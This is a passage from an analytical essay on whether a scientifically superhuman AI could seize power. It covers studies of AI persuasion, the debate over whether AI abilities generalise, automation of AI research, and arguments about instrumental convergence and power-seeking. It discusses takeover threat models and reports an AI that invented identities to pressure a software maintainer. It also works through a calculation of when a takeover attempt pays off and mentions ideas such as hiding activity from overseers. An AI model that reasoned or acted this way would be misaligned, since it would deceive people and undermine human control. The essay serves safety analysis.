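Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

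A conversation with an AI can still have some persuasive effect months later, but most of the effect fades. The fading would hardly matter if an AI only needed someone to open a door today. An AI that depended on public support would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or whether people would tire of them.

### What makes an AI persuasive

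An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared AI models with each other. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers again measured the change in people's opinions on a 100-point scale.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power as the leading models of the time would add 1.6 points to its effect, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2 points. *Post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge amount of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training.

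The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to the effect of the leading commercial models.

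So limiting access to the largest models wouldn't stop people from getting persuasive AI. A developer might also unintentionally make a model more persuasive by making it more helpful or pleasant to talk to. But a technique that works well on a weak model doesn't necessarily work on a strong one, and these results give no reason to expect persuasiveness to rise without limit.

#### Personal details, conversation and facts

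In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to each person made AI only slightly more persuasive, a surprising result given how many people worry about it. Models that knew people's political views, their reasons for holding them and, in some cases, details such as age and party were about 0.4 points more persuasive. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence helped more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

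Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the model moved them almost three points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in American experiments that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both studies found that tailoring adds little, but their results on conversation differ. They used different issues and different kinds of interaction, so the reason isn't obvious.

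#### Accuracy

The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that 81 per cent were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

However, the false claims didn't seem to be what changed people's minds, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The false claims probably appeared because a model that has to produce a great many facts runs out of good ones. An AI that wanted help with something harmless would therefore gain little by lying. Lying becomes useful when the truth would put people off, as it presumably would in most cases for an AI attempting a takeover.

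### Reaching voters

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to talk. A political campaign first has to get people's attention, which costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) accounts for this cost using simulations based on real campaign conditions. It estimates that persuading one American voter costs $48 to $74 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

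So with a million dollars, a campaign could persuade between about 13,500 and 21,000 voters using AI, and 10,000 without it. That could easily decide a close local election. But AI would only make something campaigns already do between a quarter and a half cheaper, which is much less dramatic than the results against the debaters might suggest. The researchers thought chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial threat to democracy at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to them. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

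That condition is changing. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so an AI they already use wouldn't have to pay for their attention. It could change their opinions while helping them with something else. But researchers and journalists constantly test popular chatbots, and somebody would probably notice if one gave millions of people the same slanted advice.

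### A prediction that people would keep up

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society, rather than as a new species with a mind of its own. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

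Changing your mind about a policy or giving 21 pence to a children's charity doesn't seriously go against your own interests. Handing your savings to a stranger or giving an AI control of your company would be a much better test of whether people can be persuaded to act against their interests. People have good reasons to resist such requests, and they become more careful as the possible loss gets bigger.

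*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists persuasion among the subjects on which the essay's predictions were already false or soon would be. The 2026 experiments partly support this. They show that AI can beat highly trained people at some kinds of persuasion, which makes it harder to believe that humans are already near the limit of what is possible. But they don't test the prediction itself, because the debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in text they had prepared. The AI won mainly by supplying more facts, so a team with good notes might have caught up.

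An earlier experiment came closer to testing self-interest. Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their answers. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, Claude was more persuasive than the humans, even though the humans could earn bonuses. Claude was also better at pushing quiz-takers towards wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants without special training, and the quiz-takers could lose only a small amount.

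One study used trained persuaders but asked for nothing that would hurt the participants, while the other used untrained persuaders and asked people to do something that hurt them slightly. Nobody seems to have tested whether trained persuaders can get people to do something that would hurt them badly, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically. Researchers can't try to talk people out of their savings, for example. The best evidence may eventually come from fraud, because criminals try to do this every day, although they don't report how often they succeed.

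### From a survey to a takeover

The experiments differ from a takeover in ways that probably make AI look more dangerous than it is. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and nobody had warned them that their partner might try to trick them. They also had no time to reconsider, whereas an engineer who receives a strange request can wait a few days, check the company's rules or ask a colleague.

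No one argued for the other side, either. When a rival is present, people hear the flaws in the AI's argument as well as its strengths. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 independently judged debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It was older and weaker than the models in the 2026 experiments, so a current one might do better. Still, these debates are a better guide to persuasion in public life, where anything important has opponents.

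The clearest real attempt came in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an Anthropic model taking a hacking test with open internet access invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Other differences could make AI look less dangerous than it is. An average effect may be the wrong thing to measure, because an AI looking for a helper can choose whom to ask. If it can work out who is lonely, in debt or already on its side, it doesn't need most people to agree. It could also talk to the same person every day for a year. The small benefit of personal information in the 2025 study came from a short questionnaire, which reveals far less than a close friend would know.

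People sometimes take an AI's side even when it hasn't tried to recruit them. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. He published his conversations with it, and Google fired him. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched a new model, and so many users complained that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. Neither case involved anything like a takeover, but both suggest that people might defend an AI they have come to care about without it having to persuade them.

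Warnings may help less than one would hope. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't appear to make it less persuasive. But most people would presumably react more strongly to a warning that the AI wants to harm them.

### Workers who don't know the purpose

An AI could hire people for jobs that look innocent, so that it wouldn't have to persuade them to support its real aims. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the United States processed uranium for the atomic bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Most of them didn't know what the factories were for. They watched dials and turned knobs, and many found out only from the news of the attack.

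This shows that a very large project can keep its purpose secret from nearly everyone working on it. But the workers knew that they worked for the government, that the country was at war and that secrecy was normal. They also had managers and scientists above them who knew the purpose and could correct mistakes. An AI could perhaps replace the managers, but it would have to give workers an equally good reason not to ask questions.

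A much smaller case is the murder of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. The two women who smeared poison on his face said they thought they were being paid to play a prank for a television show. If their account is true, the people behind the killing got them to do it without persuading them that killing was right. They still had to find the women, win their trust and deceive them with a convincing story.

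An AI that uses unwitting workers therefore still has to persuade people, but this is easier because it doesn't have to change their values. It has to pay reliably, divide the work so that no single job looks suspicious, and have an answer ready for anyone who gets curious. This gets harder as the project grows, because workers can tell each other what they've been asked to do.

### Robots and other AI systems

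Using robots instead of people removes the need to explain what a job is for and the risk that someone will refuse it on grounds of conscience. This matters most when the job involves using force. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union. Their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and special forces were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building. A government or an AI with robot soldiers wouldn't have to worry about such a refusal.

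However, robots need electricity, spare parts and repairs. As long as people provide these, an AI that relies on robots still relies on people, although on fewer of them and in different jobs. For example, it needs mechanics who are willing to come to work rather than soldiers who are willing to shoot. It could do without people only once robots could maintain themselves and build more robots from raw materials, which would take mines, chip factories and much else.

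An AI might instead get help from other AI systems. If a bank uses AI to approve payments, an AI that wants to move money has to get past that system rather than a human clerk. The two might cooperate because they share a goal, or one might trick the other. Either way, the bank's managers made the important decision earlier, when they let the system approve payments without asking anyone.

When people hand a job over to machines, an AI has one fewer person to persuade, bribe or fool. But automation doesn't remove the people who might intervene. A bank's managers can still withdraw the system's permissions, and the owner of a robot factory can still cut off the power. An AI that couldn't talk them out of it would have to hide what it was doing or stop them from acting.

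## Whether skill at science brings the other abilities

Perhaps nobody could build an AI like the imaginary scientist, which would be superb at science but bad at persuading, hiding from and stopping people. The package claim is that whatever makes an AI superb at science also makes it good at planning and persuading.

Whether skill at science brings other abilities with it depends on how abilities develop during training. Even if it doesn't, an AI that is good only at science might use that skill to get the abilities it lacks. For example, it could study how persuasion works, or build another AI that is good at persuading people. Whether that would work depends on how well AI can do AI research.

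### What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether people could get something extremely valuable out of an AI before AI became able to take over. Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, there would be three months to two years when only a few groups had AI that could destroy the world if they scaled it up. Somebody would have to use that time for a *pivotal act*, a feat big enough to stop the world from being destroyed once many others had the same technology. His usual example was destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't plan to do that.

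Ngo suggested a breakthrough in making AI safe as a pivotal act. For that to work, AI would have to become much better than people at science before it became much better at gaining power. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution shaped human minds for surviving and competing with each other, and hardly at all for doing science.
2. So the best human scientists are further from the limit of what is possible than the best human power-seekers are.
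3. Developers can train an AI on science without putting it through the kind of social competition that shaped humans.
4. It should therefore be much easier to build an AI that is as good as Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

Ngo didn't state the second premise, but the argument needs something like it. Mathematics seemed to him to be much more about recognising patterns than a chief executive's job, which requires staying motivated, remembering what happened months ago and continuing to work towards the same ends. An AI that learned only mathematics wouldn't need to develop these abilities. His AI scientist that loses track after a week or a month is another example. He thought long-term memory was a specific skill, which an AI wouldn't have unless its training rewarded it.

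Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a limit would hold. He recalled that researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one, which wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky. If an AI were trained on one-day projects, a tenfold increase would let it keep track for ten days, and a hundredfold increase for more than three months.

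One of Yudkowsky's own arguments can be set out in the same way:

1. Proving theorems, inventing machines and taking over the world are all searches for actions that lead to a particular result.
2. Training that makes an AI good enough at one of them tends to produce general machinery for this kind of search.
3. General machinery also works on the others, even if nobody trained the AI on them.
4. So an AI that is sufficiently superhuman at science will be close to being able to take over.

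He compared this to driving. A system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not you want it to, because the two tasks are nearly identical.

The comparison makes the third premise seem more likely to be true than it is. A car's colour doesn't affect how it handles, but persuading a technician takes knowledge of people that a chemist doesn't need. Learning to fly a plane after learning to drive may be a better comparison. A good driver would probably crash a plane, but might learn to fly one faster than someone who has never steered anything.

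Human history partly supports Yudkowsky. People whose ancestors evolved to chip stone tools now design cars, though no part of the brain evolved for that. But Ngo pointed out that genes can pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn almost everything again. This favours minds that can learn anything. An AI can keep what it learned in training, so it may be under less pressure to become a general learner. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a real difference.

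Each also thought that ignorance would bias the other's guesses. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will imagine them to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear. Since ignorance can bias guesses in either direction, neither man's intuition is much of a guide.

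#### The exception for mathematics

Yudkowsky conceded more about theorem-proving than about any other ability. Besides allowing for the shallow theorem-prover described earlier, he thought a superhuman prover that wasn't an agent was plausibly much easier to build than other kinds of superhuman AI. It would still need something to direct its search, as AlphaZero has, but that part might not need to be able to reflect on itself. He also thought skill at proving theorems would probably turn into skill at taking over more slowly than other skills would.

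He didn't know of any pivotal act that required only a proof. If anyone had shown him one, he would have made it his main line of research at once. So the concession didn't make him much more hopeful, though it gave Ngo a clear example of an ability that might develop largely by itself.

### How their expectations compare with events

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky made predictions about what AI would be able to do. The table compares several of their expectations from the two conversations with the situation in late 2026.

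| Expectation | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ngo: mathematics is like Go, so AI can do it with shallow thinking | AI had contributed to proofs of famous conjectures, but nobody had shown how shallow its thinking was |
| Ngo: an AI might do science well for days but lose track over weeks | METR's longest measured time horizon was at least 16 hours, and its tests couldn't reliably measure more |
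| Yudkowsky: GPT-4 won't write reasonable science papers that are correct | It had no record of doing so unaided |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-5 largely won't either, if it is GPT-3 with more layers and training | Language models were writing correct research papers in mathematics, but their training had changed |
| Yudkowsky: there will probably be less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world | Too early to judge |

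Ngo was right that AI would become good at mathematics early. Yudkowsky also expected mathematics to be shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. The order in which AI gained abilities also supports Ngo, since AI was doing original mathematics within about a year of Claude losing money running an office shop.

But the systems that did the mathematics were general language models, not the isolated theorem-provers the two men had discussed. They can also write software, argue about politics and manage simulated businesses. This supports Yudkowsky's view less than it may seem to, because the companies trained them on many kinds of material, starting with an enormous amount of text written by and about people. Their abilities don't show what would happen if somebody trained a system on mathematics alone.

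The economist Noah Smith describes an experiment with GPT-5 and an automated laboratory in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay in his newsletter Noahpinion. GPT-5 proposed experiments, received the results and chose the next ones, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. According to a commentator Smith quotes, the system tried 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month.

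In 2021 Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out an AI that did science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though it would have surprised him. The protein experiments look rather like that, but they had a measurable goal and a huge number of similar options, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could invent a new theory the same way.

His prediction about GPT-5 is harder to judge because he was talking about a larger version of GPT-3, and OpenAI also trained the actual GPT-5 with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Still, anyone who had relied on the prediction would have been surprised by how soon language models did competent research.

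None of this settles which of them is right about generalisation. In the first conversation they agreed that a rough test for shallowness is to give the AI a problem slightly unlike anything in its training and see whether it fails. But companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which problems are unfamiliar. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about an AI that is *sufficiently* superhuman at science, and experts were still rejecting some AI-led research in 2026, so the lack of an AI takeover so far is hardly evidence against him.

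### Whether test scores rise together

If the same mechanisms produce many abilities, an AI that is good at one thing should usually be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. It gives each pair of benchmarks a correlation, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

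Other researchers have looked for a *common factor*, a single hidden quantity that would account for many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac also found a general factor, using 591 models and 12 tests.

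Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies conflict partly because their tests don't cover a wide enough range of abilities. For example, a study that only tests book learning can't show that social skill is separate.

#### Why a common factor might mislead

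If children aged five to eighteen were tested on spelling and on throwing a ball, their scores would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both, but practising spelling doesn't improve anyone's throw. AI models also get better at many things from year to year as companies spend more on them. If release date accounted for three-quarters of the variation in each of two scores, and the remaining variation were unrelated, the correlation between the scores would be 0.75, about what Epoch found.

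Epoch itself warns that tests covering models from many different years tend to correlate more strongly, because a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost anything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A company could make an AI that is good at everything by training each ability separately, and that wouldn't show that the abilities depend on each other.

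Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. The deep world is close to Yudkowsky's view and the contingent world to Ngo's. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

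Small differences between models might help to show which world we are in. In Epoch's data, the largest component accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker one separated models that did well at long practical tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The author named it "Claudiness" because the first group was mostly versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on practical coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The author took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right, since the component was only borderline significant.

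#### Comparing AI with people

Differences between abilities become much larger when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. A single scale can't represent both patterns, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used four in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

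At the end of August 2026, the Lab estimated that the best models were better than every human group at scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of hard science questions, the best model got 94.6 per cent right and experts got 81.2 per cent. On long practical tasks, the models were only about level with skilled generalists, and on abstract puzzles they were probably better than the average person but worse than experts. The Lab notes that the science result comes more from wide recall than from research ability.

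These estimates are rough. The researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the unevenness is too large for missing data alone to explain, and it weakens the idea that an AI must reach the human level in everything at about the same time. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI with uneven abilities could still have enough of each one that a takeover required.

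### Training on one task and testing on another

A more direct way to test whether skill in one subject brings other abilities is to train a model on that subject alone and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a small model using only mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows their scores in per cent. Of the copies that learned by imitation, it includes only the one that did better at mathematics.

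| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Everyday language tasks, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, and also at planning questions, which nobody had trained them on. Some of the gain in planning may only reflect answers that the original model gave in the wrong form. The imitating copy got worse at coding and much worse at everyday language, whereas the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved at both. So whether skill at mathematics carries over to other abilities depends a great deal on how the model acquired it. The reinforcement-learning result is the more relevant one, because leading companies now rely heavily on that method.

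But reinforcement learning on one subject doesn't improve every other skill. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used it to train small models on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved the models' mathematics. Science improved a little after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the models practised them directly. Given this, it would be rash to assume that training a model on science would also make it persuasive.

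Some researchers have tried the reverse, training on contests and testing on mathematics. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, had small models play murder mysteries in which one character hides that they are the killer and the others try to identify them. The training improved the models' social reasoning and mathematics. In *Stratagem* (2026), models that played competitive games against themselves got better at mathematics, general reasoning and code. The researchers observed that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks that only work in one game, so they had to reward reasoning that looked useful elsewhere.

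These results suggest that planning against opponents and solving mathematics problems have something in common. For the imaginary scientist, though, training in science would have to improve social skill, and transfer from deception games to mathematics doesn't guarantee transfer in that direction. The models were also small, and none of the experiments tested whether a model trained only on science became better at influencing real people.

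### Persuasion, and skills with little room to improve

The persuasion experiments come closer to testing this, because they compare models of different general ability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive when the models had the same further training. They found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained in their own ways. For those models, they estimated a gain of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in computing, with a margin of error from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.9.

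*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 persuaded better than smaller ones. The experiment used environments the researchers had built, so it is weaker evidence than a study of real people. Together, the results suggest that general ability helps with persuasion but that specific training can easily matter more. This fits a weak version of the package claim, in which a great scientist would be a decent persuader but not necessarily a great one.

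Smith offers another reason why AI might not become superhuman at everything. He thinks evolution may have already brought people close to the best possible performance at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from very little data, using judgement and putting ideas into words. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith suggests that AI may surpass Tao at mathematics but never get much better than thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant.

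The contest with the debate champions somewhat supports this idea, because the AI seems to have won mostly through speed, which computers have always been good at. But nobody has shown that the champions were close to a limit, and Smith presents the idea only as a possibility.

A low ceiling also wouldn't make an AI harmless. Smith would bet that AI could already defeat humans if it had lasting autonomy and memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He doesn't include superhuman charm among these conditions.

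### Getting the missing abilities through research

Suppose Ngo is right, and someone builds an AI that is superb at science but poor at persuasion. It might treat persuasion as a research problem. Reading psychology wouldn't be enough, because plenty of psychologists are unpersuasive, but it could use the findings to train itself or another model.

On a small scale, researchers have already used AI to study persuasion and make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), they had one model explain why some tweets were more persuasive than others, then trained a small model on the explanations. The small model became more persuasive than models like GPT-4.

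Persuasion may therefore be one of the easier abilities to add. The researcher needs data on how people respond, a way to score each attempt, and some computing power. An AI that spoke to nobody would have trouble getting new data, but one with access to a popular chatbot's conversations would have plenty. It would still have to run the experiments without its owners objecting.

Strategy would be harder to learn, because an AI can't repeat a ten-year plan until it works. It could practise in games and simulations, as the models in *Stratagem* did, and some of that practice might carry over. But a simulated government is only as realistic as the AI's understanding of real ones, so the AI might learn strategies that would fail against real governments.

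The other option is for the AI to build a more capable successor to do the persuading and planning. This requires skill at AI research. The successor would also have to share its maker's goals, and human developers don't yet have a reliable way to give their own systems the goals they intend.

#### How much AI research AI can do

The best-documented attempts to automate AI research come from AI companies. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

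Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to investigate. Anthropic also compared models' and people's choices of what to do next in research sessions, according to the website gentic.news. In November 2025 the best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time, which is about even. By April 2026 a newer model's choice won 64 per cent of the time. That is quick progress on a skill many people expected AI to take longer to learn. Anthropic still considered people better at judging which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

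In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of this work.

These findings are compatible because the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only twice as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into it when Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

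It also explains why employees' impressions can differ so much from the company's overall pace. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that Claude had multiplied their output by about four. People may really produce four times as much code while the company waits for reviewers, computing power or long training runs.

In 2026 AI could do much of the work of building its successors, but it couldn't do it alone, and people still decided what the successors were for. An AI that wanted to give its successor better social skills would have had to get that past the people supervising it. The delay from human review is also a form of protection, and it would disappear if companies let AI do the reviewing too.

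A scientific AI may never need to take this route, because companies are already training AI to sell, negotiate and manage long projects. A company could still choose to build a scientific AI without these skills if abilities are as separate as Ngo thought, but not if Yudkowsky is right.

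## Whether a capable scientist would seek power

The technology claim rests on the assumption that the AI wants power. An AI that learned persuasion and strategy along with science could still not want power, so anyone who expects a takeover needs a separate argument that the AI would attempt one.

### The argument that most goals call for power

The usual argument is instrumental convergence, which in premises goes roughly like this:

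1. The AI chooses its actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome.
2. For almost any outcome, money, computing power and influence would help to bring it about.
3. The AI is less likely to succeed if people switch it off or change its goal.
4. The AI understands all this.
5. So it will try to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.

Suppose someone gives the imaginary AI scientist the goal of curing malaria. More computers would let it examine more drugs, and it can't finish the work if the staff shut it down. It would therefore have a reason to seek power, even though its goal doesn't mention power and even if it doesn't enjoy power or dislike anyone.

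The weak point is the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that more power would help a toddler or a toad get what it wants, but this doesn't mean that either is disposed to disempower humanity. Toads don't understand power, but most adults do, and few of them spend their lives pursuing it. One answer is that hardly anyone tries to found a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent pursues power depends on how hard it is to get and what else the agent could be doing, so the argument needs another premise about these two factors.

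### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves from one situation to another and collects rewards. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They measured an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals.

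Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final situation, or stay on and choose among three others. If rewards are assigned to the four situations at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent stays on in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 situations, the agent would stay on 99 per cent of the time. The theorems generalise this to worlds with the right kind of symmetry. In those worlds, for most ways of distributing the rewards, an optimal agent that gives enough weight to future rewards keeps its options open.

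The proof is sound, but unlike the agents in it, trained AI systems are not optimal, and developers don't choose their goals at random. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has pointed out that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to think that a particular car won't work. If training can reliably produce harmless goals, it hardly matters that most possible goals are dangerous. Turner and a co-author later extended the result to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, provided that someone could redirect them towards a wide range of goals. The extension doesn't show which goals training produces, and Turner has warned against drawing conclusions about trained systems from the theorems on optimal ones.

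Keeping options open in a small mathematical world also falls far short of taking over the real one, where people fight back. So the theorems support the second and third premises, that power is widely useful and that shutdown would interfere with an AI's goals, but they don't establish the missing premise about the downsides of seeking power.

### Carlsmith's conditions

In an essay written after his 2021 report, Carlsmith says he used to leave instrumental convergence too vague, and he sets out what must be true of an AI before it would seek power in the way people worry about. He keeps the two conditions from his report, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and adds several more.

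| Condition | A scientific AI that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| Planning drives its behaviour | It can write a good business plan but doesn't choose its words for their effects |
| It carries out the plans it makes | It starts a project and drifts off to something else |
| It considers plans for gaining power | It searches only through possible experiments |
| It cares about outcomes in the world | It cares only whether each proof is valid |
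| It cares about them for long enough | It has to finish in ten minutes, too soon for new power to be of use |
| Trying is its best option overall | It expects to fail, or does well enough by cooperating |

Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because customers want assistants that can plan and finish long projects, such as designing and running a new science experiment. He is less sure that the systems will care about the distant future. Much useful work takes little time, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that plans over an unlimited period, although a five-year plan to grow a company might be long enough to be dangerous. An AI could also end up caring about the distant future by accident, for example if it learned to prevent harm and didn't distinguish between harm now and harm in a century.

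He considers the last condition the least certain, even for a superintelligence.

### When an attempt would be worth it

Carlsmith compares the AI's choice to that of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to leave her normal life and live under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how she feels about lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. An AI has to weigh the same things when it chooses between its best plan for gaining power and its best alternative.

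A simplified version fits in one line. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *C* be how much it values succeeding, failing and cooperating. Trying is worthwhile only if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose that *S* is 1, *F* is 0 and *C* is 0.8. The left side is then *p*, so the AI gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. The table changes one value at a time, again with invented numbers.

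| Situation | *S* | *F* | *C* | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Above 80% |
| Failure would be much worse for it | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | Above 90% |
| It dislikes the lying a takeover would involve | 0.85 | 0 | 0.8 | Above 94% |
| It expects its owners to replace it soon | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Above 20% |
| It would have to share control with another AI | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | No chance is high enough |

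Social skill matters because it affects *p*. Suppose a plan works only if three people agree to help, and each decides independently. An AI that persuades people 95 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent chance of winning over all three, which is above the 80 per cent it needs. One that persuades them half the time has a 12.5 per cent chance and does better by cooperating. The two AIs could be equally good at science and want the same things. Weak social skills can therefore remove an AI's reason to seek power as well as its means, which supports the critics who say that science isn't enough.

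This is only partly reassuring. The AI would act on its own estimate of its chances, and a system that misreads people may also misjudge how persuasive it is. It might then try to take power and fail, which could do a lot of damage but would at least warn everybody. Robots or money could also raise its chances without making it more persuasive. And because cooperating now doesn't prevent it from trying later, an AI with poor chances might wait for better ones, as Karnofsky feared.

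The calculation also suggests two ways to make AI safer. Carlsmith calls them *option control*, which means changing what the AI can do and what the consequences would be, and *motivation control*, which means changing what it wants. Societies use both against crime when people lock their doors and teach children that stealing is wrong. Neither has to be perfect if the two together make cooperation the better choice for the AI.

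#### If takeover were easy

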